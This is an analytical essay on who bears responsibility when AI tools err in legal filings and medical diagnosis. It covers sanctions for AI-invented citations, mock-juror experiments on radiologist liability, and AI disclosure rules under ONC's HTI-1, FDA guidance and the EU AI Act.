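Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, so the list cannot show what share of them contain invented citations. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1% of them, or 100 briefs, contain an invented case. The next year they file 100,000, but warnings have cut the rate to 0.2%. The number of bad briefs doubles to 200, even though the warnings prevented another 800. A rising count therefore shows that warnings do not prevent every failure, but it does not measure how many they prevent.

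Manasco overlooked this problem when she wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". The number of cases can't establish that stronger penalties are needed, though she may be right that they are. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* argues that without central records, neither Congress nor the courts can tell whether larger sanctions, or orders to disclose AI use, deter anyone.

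A falling count is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and only 117 in the fourth by late November, although some decisions may not have reached the list yet. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, better tools lowered the count after three years of publicity had failed to, but more careful checking would also have lowered it.

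*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, which gives a rate of one in 41,000. This suggests the problem affects a tiny share of litigation, but the rate is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, because the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used it and the 955 include only cases in which somebody caught the invented citations.

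### Who answers for the error

American courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the federal rules for civil cases, a lawyer who signs certifies that the legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and the Supreme Court has said that this responsibility is personal and cannot be delegated. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that if ignorance of AI's risks was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

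The penalty often depends on what the lawyer does after being caught. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Its author, Heather Hersh, first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when the court asked directly. The court fined her $2,500 and said that it would probably have been more lenient had she been honest. In November 2026, Ohio's supreme court indefinitely suspended a lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

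Clients can suffer too. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that Stephen Aarons's brief in a New Mexico murder appeal included witnesses and police testimony invented by ChatGPT. The state's supreme court fined Aarons $5,000 for contempt and found that he had shown "a lack of concern for his client". *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that Aarons admitted he had not verified the brief's facts or law before filing it and had not told his client about the errors.

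Courts in these proceedings largely leave the vendors' responsibility unexamined. Rule 11 allows them to sanction lawyers, law firms and parties to a case, but not ordinarily the company that made the software. Courts often don't know which tool was involved. Vaquill found a tool named in only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. ChatGPT was the most common, but roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. A lawyer or client seeking compensation from a vendor would have to bring a separate claim, and the vendor would presumably reply that the lawyer had a duty to check the citations.

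### Is it fair to blame only the lawyer?

Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that although AI produces false citations, lawyers are at fault when these reach a court. This is persuasive where the citation is wholly invented, because the lawyer knows the risk, can check conclusively whether the case exists, and can delete the citation. The filings reviewed after *Johnson v. Dunn* averaged about seven citations each, so looking them all up would usually take less than an hour. A radiologist who had to reread 1,890 scans to find one missed cancer would be much less at fault for not checking.

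Time pressure explains less than one might expect. Reeves returned his edits to the second motion at about 2:45 on a Sunday morning, which suggests a heavy workload. But the firm filed the motion more than 37 hours later, on Monday afternoon, and it contained only one false citation. Time pressure is a better excuse for a lawyer who receives a finished document just before the deadline. A Delaware judge recently found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, a local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute but still accepted responsibility.

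Delegation is a more serious problem. Cranford did not normally check citations that his supervisors added, and Lunsford expected whoever added a citation to have verified it. A warning about AI was of limited use to either man because neither knew he was reading AI output. Manasco replied that they had to check the motions whatever the source. That rule is sound, but a junior lawyer may hesitate to question a partner's research. Butler Snow acknowledged that it needed to make clear to junior lawyers that they must verify what senior colleagues send them, and it promised to review every citation before filing. The firm could have required both earlier, so releasing it entirely seems lenient.

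The argument that citations are easy to check is weakest when the cited case is real. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for something it does not support will pass a database search and perhaps a quick skim. Elrod observed that AI now often errs by attributing false quotations or statements of law to real cases. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, also describes these errors as difficult to discover.

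In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the federal Sixth Circuit dealt with errors of this kind from CoCounsel, an AI product that Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers. Steven Howe, who had never been disciplined in a 40-year career, was the court-appointed lawyer for a man appealing his sentence for drug crimes. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents to CoCounsel, which drafted the brief, and Howe then spent six hours adding to the draft. All the cases at issue were real, but the brief contained three false quotations and misdescribed two decisions.

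The brief said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in one earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Anyone who looked up the outcome would have noticed. The mistake about the other case was harder to catch. The court had thrown out an increase in the sentence, as the brief said, but because of a narrow point about counting that had nothing to do with Howe's client. A lawyer who checked only that the case existed and that the defendant had won would have missed it.

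The Sixth Circuit removed Howe, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. The court cited the Stanford test as evidence that tools from trusted providers also carry risks, and held that lawyers must verify both their citations and what they say about the sources they cite.

Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, question whether courts should punish such errors harshly when they usually do little substantive harm, and want judges to distinguish recklessness from honest mistakes. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the law firm Butler Snow similarly pointed out that real cases supported every proposition for which the invented ones had been cited. Judge Manasco called that luck, and feared that a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip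 checking their citations. Her reasoning applies better to invented cases, which any search would expose, than to subtle misreadings that a lawyer could miss in an honest review.

A lawyer should still read a decision before telling a court what it says, whether the summary came from AI or from a junior colleague. But reading every case properly takes hours, which uses up much of the time the software is supposed to save. A measured error rate would be more useful for misdescribed cases than for invented ones, because it could help a lawyer decide whether the tool's summaries were worth having at all. A vendor is better placed to measure that rate than any one lawyer. A promise of "hallucination-free" citations is a poor substitute, since a tool could cite only real cases and still misdescribe them.

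## Mock jurors who are told an AI's error rate

When an American patient sues a doctor and the case goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was careless. Researchers have given members of the public short accounts of such lawsuits to see how an AI's part in the mistake affects this judgment. In the main experiment on error rates, people who learned how often the AI erred put less blame on the radiologist being sued. A sceptic who thinks disclosure mainly makes the doctor answerable would have expected the opposite.

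### The moral crumple zone

The sceptic fears that when an automated system fails, people will blame the nearest human, even though that person had little control over it, and the technology will keep its good reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, control passed to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus had already begun to replace on this model because of icing. The design of the controls also kept each pilot from feeling what the other was doing.

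Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses, and journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the technicians had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned, apart from patients' reports of pain. On that reasoning, disclosing an error rate could make a professional more likely to be blamed, because a doctor who knows that a tool fails can no longer plead ignorance as the technicians could.

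Elish wrote about public blame, not legal liability, and picked famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is. An experiment would be better evidence if it found that people blame a professional more for a mistake made with a machine than for the same mistake made without one, even though the professional had less control with the machine. It should also show whether they blame the machine's maker less.

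*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports related experiments in which about 1,800 people judged a bank employee who processed loans with a partner. Something had gone wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't indicate whose fault it was. On a 100-point scale, people held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when they had to imagine being the employee. This fits Elish's idea, but the extra blame may be justified, because a human partner can take a share of the responsibility and software probably can't.

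In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 American mock jurors divided the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that deployed an AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked jurors to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, jurors moved part of its share to the user or the victim instead of the company.

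Much of that was rescaling. A juror who had given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15% could divide the AI's share among the other three in proportion, which would raise the user's to 41%. Once Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, jurors put extra blame on the user or the victim in only 26 of 95 answers. The cases included a voice-cloning scam and a leaked manuscript, so they are quite different from clinical oversight.

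How overseers see their own position also matters. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone while an AI system limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. The number of options did not change how much responsibility they assigned to the AI or to its developer.

### Five versions of a lawsuit

In a study published in NEJM AI in 2025, the psychologist Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and others tested whether people would blame a radiologist for a missed diagnosis. They recruited 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Each person read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, then sided with the patient or the radiologist by saying whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

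The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the story. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share who sided with the patient in each version.

| What the mock jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
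| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were clearly harshest on the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, they judged the radiologist about as harshly as when there was no AI.

These results don't show a moral crumple zone, which Elish describes as a person taking the blame when a machine fails. The AI's failure did not add to the radiologist's blame. Jurors blamed the radiologist more when the AI was right and the radiologist, who had full control of the final report, was wrong. They had some reason to, since an AI's alarm shows that the bleed was detectable and gives the radiologist a specific reason to look again. The reported results cover only the radiologist, so they can't show whether the AI's developer escaped blame.

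Telling jurors either error rate helped the radiologist in the brain-bleed case. Support for the patient fell from 50% to 34% when jurors learned the false omission rate (the share of all-clears that are wrong), and from 72.9% to 48.8% when they learned the false discovery rate (the share of alarms that are wrong). The second drop eliminated the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. The effects in the cancer case were in the same direction but only six or seven percentage points, which could easily be due to chance with about 136 people in each group. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen the two illnesses and their outcomes differently.

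### Why a number might lower the blame

Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect" (Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). Jurors who believe this will think badly of a doctor who contradicts the AI. Telling them any error rate would correct the belief, and reminding them that machines make mistakes may also make them more forgiving of human mistakes.

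Jurors may instead have reasoned from the figures themselves. If a tool whose all-clears are 99% right missed this bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. If half of a tool's alarms are false, a doctor has some excuse for dismissing one. The two explanations predict different results for a tool with few false alarms. If jurors only need reminding that AI is fallible, hearing that the false discovery rate is 5% should help the radiologist too. If they reason from the figure, hearing it should hurt the radiologist, who would have dismissed an alarm that was very likely right. The experiment used only one value for each rate, so it can't show which explanation is right.

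The 50% false discovery rate also probably shouldn't have helped the radiologist so much. At that rate, half of flagged scans show a bleed, and missing one can leave a patient with permanent brain damage, so a flag is a strong warning. A radiologist who looked again carefully and still saw nothing may not have been negligent, but the false discovery rate doesn't show that this radiologist looked again carefully.

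In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would probably offer a different figure. Suppose a tool flags 90% of scans that show a bleed and correctly clears 95% of those that don't. If 5% of scans show a bleed, roughly half the tool's alarms will be false, and the radiologist's lawyer could tell the jury so. The patient's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that the tool is right about 95% of patients without a bleed and that the radiologist ignored it. Nobody seems to have tested how jurors respond to hearing both figures.

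### What the jurors knew and what the radiologist knew

Bernstein and colleagues gave error rates to mock jurors after the mistake. A supplier usually gives them to the doctor beforehand, which could have the opposite effect in court. The patient's lawyer could argue that the radiologist knew about the danger and was therefore more at fault for not guarding against it. The supplier would also have reason to stress the disclosure, as drug makers do under the learned intermediary doctrine.

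No published experiment appears to have tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently when the radiologist also knew the AI's error rate. The researchers varied what jurors knew about the AI, but not what the radiologist knew. A suitable test would tell every juror the error rate and vary whether the radiologist had received it before reading the scan.

The closest real example is *Johnson v. Dunn*, in which the law firm's warnings about AI counted against the partner who had ignored them. But he could have looked up each citation, while a radiologist who knew only that 1% of all-clears are wrong would have no such obvious step to take, and jurors might see that. They might also be kinder to a radiologist who could say, "I knew that half of these alarms were false, so I relied on my own reading." A warning would probably count most against a radiologist if the supplier had named the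 kind of bleed its tool often misses and the patient had that kind.

### Reading the scan twice

The same group then tested whether a hospital's procedures affect blame. In a 2026 experiment, 282 people read about the brain-bleed case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it once without the AI and again with the AI's result. In both versions, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleed, and the patient received a blood thinner that made the bleeding worse.

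AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist did two. The second reading reduced blame to roughly the level for a radiologist who had no AI.

Both radiologists made the same mistake with the same harm, so the jurors were crediting the extra reading. They may have thought it showed more care or proved that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, but the experiment did not examine their reasons (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). Reading first can also reduce the harm from wrong advice, so it might both catch mistakes and protect the doctor. It takes longer, though, and Bernstein said each practice must weigh the time against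 the legal risk (AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026)). Nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the bleed.

### Following AI for legal safety

Legal scholars have argued that doctors are safest from liability when they give standard care, whatever an AI recommends. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether the public agrees. It surveyed about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed comprehension checks and met the other criteria.

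Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor followed the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed her. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame.

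Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included physicians because German courts appoint medical experts and rely heavily on them instead of a jury.

| The doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
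|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident misprint on a seven-point scale.)

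The first American survey contradicts the scholars. Doctors were rated 1.22 points higher when they followed the AI's advice, whichever dose they gave, and 0.68 points higher when they gave the standard dose. People thought it slightly more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on an AI's advice than to give the standard dose against it.

By 2023, the AI's support raised American participants' ratings of the doctor by only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The general pattern was the same, but ratings no longer differed significantly between doctors who accepted and doctors who rejected advice to give the unusual dose. The two surveys can't show why the effect shrank. The German physicians were more lenient overall, and they rated a doctor who followed the AI just as highly for the unusual dose as for the standard one. All the groups gave the lowest rating to the doctor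 who rejected advice to give standard care.

In these stories, the public was more forgiving of doctors who followed the AI's bad advice than of doctors who rejected advice that was presumably good. But an overseer who rejects bad advice will inevitably reject some good advice by mistake. If jurors punish that mistake more than following bad advice, a doctor has a legal reason to defer to the AI even when it is probably wrong.

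Baird makes this point about radiologists. If they disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong, "this will be used against you", and the resulting caution leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients, according to Penn State. The pressure to agree is strongest when the AI raises an alarm. A radiologist who never dared to dismiss an alarm from the screening tool in the first section would send 5,425 people for more tests to find 450 cancers, the same result as if no one had reviewed the alarms.

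Telling jurors the false discovery rate might relieve some of this pressure. If radiologists expected a jury to learn that most of a tool's alarms are false, they could dismiss an alarm with less fear of a lawsuit when they had good evidence against it. The error rate might then improve oversight even if it didn't help radiologists spot wrong outputs. No experiment has yet shown that doctors behave this way.

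Doctors may not know that the public would give them credit for following AI. Those in interview studies seem to expect little protection from doing so. All ten physicians quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), a study of AI that explains its advice, worried that relying on the AI uncritically could count as negligence. One said that as the prescribing physician, "it's still 100% on me". Another thought that following the institution's guidelines "protects you from liability", and a third worried about the legal effect of documenting whether they accepted the AI's advice. A physician in *It's still 100% on me* (2026) saw no legal difference between departing from guidelines because of an AI and because of a colleague's opinion.

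Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also uneasy about disagreeing with an AI. But one said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Doctors who believe they will be blamed either way have less reason to defer to the AI than the mock-juror experiments suggest. They may instead rely on guidelines or order another test.

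### From a short story to a verdict

Participants in these experiments read a brief story and answer alone. In a real malpractice trial, jurors hear from witnesses for days and then debate the verdict together. Each side normally brings its own medical expert. The radiologist's expert might say that the bleed was almost invisible, while the patient's expert might say that any competent radiologist would have seen it. Such testimony could easily influence jurors more than an error rate would.

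Deliberation could make the effect of an error rate larger or smaller. Suppose each of a jury's twelve members initially leans the way participants did in the brain-bleed case where the AI flagged a bleed. About 92% of such juries would start with a majority for the patient if they weren't told the error rate, compared with about 36% if they were. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the error rate would affect verdicts even more than the experiment suggests. But one juror might cancel much of that effect by pointing out that a 50% chance of a bleed is a good reason to look again.

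The ratings in the chemotherapy experiments are even less like verdicts. Nearly all the averages were above the middle of the scale, so most groups did not find even the least-liked decisions clearly unreasonable. We can't tell from a drop from 5.45 to 4.74 how many more doctors would lose in court. All these experiments also begin after a patient has been harmed, but a doctor's risk of being sued depends on how often harm happens. A doctor who is confident that an AI's advice is dangerous may still be legally safer rejecting it, because a patient who recovers has little reason to sue.

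Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' likely views still matter, because both sides consider them when negotiating a settlement. If so, an AI's published error rate could affect how much a patient receives even when no juror hears it.

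## Rules that require performance figures to reach professional users

Regulators can make developers disclose how well a tool performs before anyone uses it, whereas courts usually ask whether a warning was good enough after somebody has been hurt. Two American regimes and one European law require such disclosure to some extent, but they differ in which error rate a developer must give, whether it must hold for local patients, and who sees it and when. None requires proof that disclosure helps users catch more errors.

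### The American health-records rule

About 96% of American hospitals use federally certified software for patient records, which they need for certain Medicare programmes. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the conditions for certification. In January 2024 it published a rule, HTI-1, that covered predictive tools such as sepsis alerts. From January 2025, the rule required certified software to support 31 "source attributes" for each tool. Together these make up a model card, a developer's description of a model's data, testing, performance, intended uses and limits. The department wanted clinical users to be able to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid and safe, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

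ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) gives the text of the regulation. The attributes that concern validity are:

- the tool's validity in test data from the same source as its training data
- its validity in data from a different source
- its validity in local data
- who tested the tool on outside data, in what setting, on which patients and how
- how, and how often, someone monitors its validity over time
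- how often someone corrects its performance after finding a problem with validity or fairness.

Developers also had to cite any studies of whether the tool reduced deaths, illness or time in hospital.

ONC did not say which error rate counts as "validity", and its *DSI Resource Guide* (2024) confirms that it set no specific measures or minimum scores. A developer could report the sensitivity, the positive predictive value or only the AUC, the measure researchers used for the pretrial risk tools. A hospital could not work out from the AUC alone what share of alarms will be false, because that also depends on the base rate and the score that triggers an alarm.

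Developers could also mark several attributes as unavailable, including validity in outside data and in local data. They ordinarily had to report measured validity only in data similar to the tool's training data, where it was likely to do best. A sepsis tool could therefore satisfy the rule without any evidence that it worked in the hospital using it. The records company had to fill in the attributes only for tools it supplied as part of its own product. For tools that a hospital built itself or bought from another company, the records company had to provide the fields but could leave them empty.

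The software had to show the attributes to "a limited set of identified users", whom the hospital chose. These users could be doctors on the wards or a few administrators. Nothing required the figures to appear beside an alert, so a doctor who wanted them would have had to look for them.

HTI-1 required certified software to let users record how they responded to alerts based on published guidelines, and to let hospitals export those records. A hospital could have used the records to find out which of these alerts its doctors overrode. But doctors did not have to record anything, and the requirement did not cover predictive tools.

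### Why ONC removed the requirement

In December 2025 the office, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. ASTP/ONC (2025) wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at or changed a source attribute. Developers had told it that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information while treating patients. Developers also complained about the cost, and about competitors who made similar AI but did not have to meet the same requirements. The proposal also cited a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI.

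When the office issued HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It later reported finding no research that showed any improvement in how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

This is weak evidence that nobody used the figures. The statement about clinicians came from a trade association of the developers who wanted the requirement removed. HTI-1 did not specifically require developers to count how often users opened the attributes, and hospitals had had the information for only about a year, so a lack of public evidence was to be expected. But supporters of disclosure don't appear to have usage figures either, and the developers' claim is plausible because doctors did not reliably read warnings even about drugs they were about to prescribe, as *Sterling Drug* and *Motus* showed.

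ONC adopted the change in October 2026. It had planned to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a February letter from the California Attorney General (2026). The final rule removes only 14, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), but it still eliminates the model card requirement. A large majority of public comments had opposed removing the model cards, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, so the requirement is still in force in early December.

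### Software that a clinician can review

According to Nonalgorithmic, one of ONC's final reasons was that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA. But many of the decision-support tools in patient records never go through FDA review. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* lists the four conditions software must meet to be exempt from device regulation under the 2016 statute discussed earlier. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must display or analyse medical information, and must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

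The breast-screening tool from the first section fails immediately because it reads images. The independent-review condition matters more for tools that work from written records, such as a program that recommends a drug. A tool that fails can still be sold, but its maker must follow the rules for medical devices.

The FDA explains its approach in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. According to CITI Program, a training provider, the FDA recommends that makers tell users in plain language which patients the software is for, whether the development data represent those patients, how well the software performed in clinical validation and what its known limitations are. The software should also point out missing or unusual information about the patient. A doctor who sees that a risk score was calculated without a recent blood test has a reason to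 doubt it. However, the recommendations don't single out one error rate that every maker should report, or call for results from each hospital.

The FDA doubts that clinicians can review a recommendation properly in a hurry. Under its 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions did not meet the condition that it support a professional's decision. In January 2026 the agency dropped that limit and instead added time pressure to its discussion of independent review.

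Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that the FDA has expanded what software can do without becoming a medical device, because time pressure and automation bias no longer count under the earlier condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software is the same. Covington's reading seems better, because software must meet all four conditions to avoid device regulation, and failing the one about independent review is enough to bring it under regulation. The FDA will also consider the level of automation when it applies that condition, according to The National Law Review. But as Covington points out, the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, and an emergency doctor might describe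 most decisions that way.

The FDA thinks automation bias is especially likely in urgent situations, so it regulates the software used in them. That is probably wiser than relying on a warning, since radiologists who watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI still tended to follow its suggestions. For less urgent software, though, the statutory test depends on whether the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the recommendations. The maker does not have to show that clinicians actually review them, or that they catch mistakes when they do.

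The FDA and ONC belong to the same government department, but their reasoning is hard to reconcile. The FDA leaves some software unregulated because clinicians can review its recommendations, and it advises makers to help them by describing how the software was validated. ONC abolished its requirement to describe validation, partly on the grounds that clinicians lack the time and background to use the information. If ONC is right, some of the software the FDA leaves unregulated probably gets little effective review from anyone.

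### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the most extensive requirements of the three. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body and systems for listed uses such as ranking job applicants and helping judges research facts and law. The list does not cover software that a private law firm uses for its own research.

Article 13 requires the provider (usually the developer) to supply instructions for use. These must state the level of accuracy the user can expect, "including its metrics", and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people. A provider that knew its tool often missed tumours in dense breast tissue would have to disclose this.

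The Act does not specify which accuracy metric to report. The supplier of the screening tool might try to comply by stating that the tool is 95% accurate, but a regulator could object that Article 15 calls for "relevant" accuracy metrics and that this figure does not show how many cancers the tool misses. The supplier also does not have to measure accuracy at every hospital that buys the tool. Article 10 requires it to consider the tool's intended setting when choosing data, but a tool can work well in European screening clinics in general and do worse in one of them.

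Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan even after a 20-hour course on evaluating AI. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. In general, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act has no similar rule for diagnosis or sentencing.

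Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or court. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. These duties address conditions for oversight that giving performance figures to an individual user can't supply. "Support" might include enough time to check the AI's output, but the Act does not say so.

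Providers and deployers that break these rules can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The fines put some responsibility on organisations, although a doctor in solo practice would be a deployer herself. National law still decides whether a doctor must compensate an injured patient.

These articles don't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. A hospital could appoint well-trained radiologists with full authority to overrule the AI, and those radiologists could still look less carefully at the scans it leaves unmarked, as the readers in the eye-tracking study did.

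Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. European hospitals therefore don't yet have to meet these requirements for diagnostic AI.

| | HTI-1 | FDA's independent-review test | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
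| Error rate | A measure of validity, chosen by the developer | No particular rate; guidance recommends validation results | Accuracy, with no particular metric |
| Local population | Local validity listed, but the developer could mark it unavailable | Guidance asks whether the data represent the intended patients | Data must suit the intended setting; no test at each site |
| Who sees it, and when | Users chosen by the hospital, if they look it up | The clinician, in the software or its labelling | The deploying organisation, in the instructions for use |
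| Proof that users catch errors | Not required | Not required by the statute | Not required |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force until 28 December | In force, with guidance revised in January | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 |

### Can oversight rules protect bad tools?

A rule that makes users responsible for catching a tool's errors may do more harm than good if they can't catch them. Green (2022) argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, based on a review of 41 policies that call for human oversight and evidence that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect. The policies therefore give little protection, but they reassure officials and the public that somebody is in control. A government agency can then adopt a flawed algorithm that it would have struggled to defend without a human overseer,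 and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer.

Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

Although Green wrote about government algorithms, the objection applies well to the FDA's test, where the prospect of human review can exempt software from regulation. It applies less well to the AI Act, because providers also have duties concerning data, risk management and accuracy that they can't meet by pointing to an overseer. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a regulator who trusts the overseers to catch mistakes might accept a lower level.

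The evidence from medicine and the courts is more mixed than Green's starting point suggests. Radiologists looking for brain bleeds corrected nearly all of the AI's mistakes, while about nine in ten of the bail judges made decisions worse by overriding the algorithm. Since oversight can work well in one setting and badly in another, it is reasonable to require evidence about the particular setting, but none of the three regimes does.

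### Figures for the hospital

Some opponents of ONC's plan agreed that few clinicians read model cards. According to Nonalgorithmic, they argued that the real readers are the hospital teams who buy AI tools, approve them and monitor their safety. If so, it matters much less whether doctors read the cards.

A hospital can learn more from an error rate than a single doctor can, because it sees more patients. Suppose a supplier discloses that its sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital later identifies 40 patients who had sepsis. The alert should have caught about 36 of them, but it caught only 28. If the true sensitivity were 90% for these patients, the chance of catching so few would be less than one in a thousand. The hospital would have good reason to complain to the supplier, change the alarm threshold or stop using the alert. A doctor who treated four of the 40 and saw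 the alert miss one could not conclude that the disclosed figure was wrong, because an alert with 90% sensitivity will miss at least one patient in four about a third of the time.

To make this comparison, the hospital has to find the patients the alert missed and know what sensitivity the supplier promised. HTI-1 could help the hospital get that figure, but only if the supplier chose to report it.

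ASTP/ONC considered this use of the figures. It said there was no evidence that anyone, including administrators, opened the source attributes, and it concluded that it had been wrong to think the information would be valuable to health care organisations. Hospitals may not be able to use such figures unaided. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector has asked HHS for help with evaluating and governing AI tools. But having less information about the tools would hardly make evaluation easier for hospitals that need help with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes keeping the attributes as one part of continuous monitoring and making them machine-readable. Software could then alert a hospital when a tool fell short of its published figures, without anyone having to open a model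 card.

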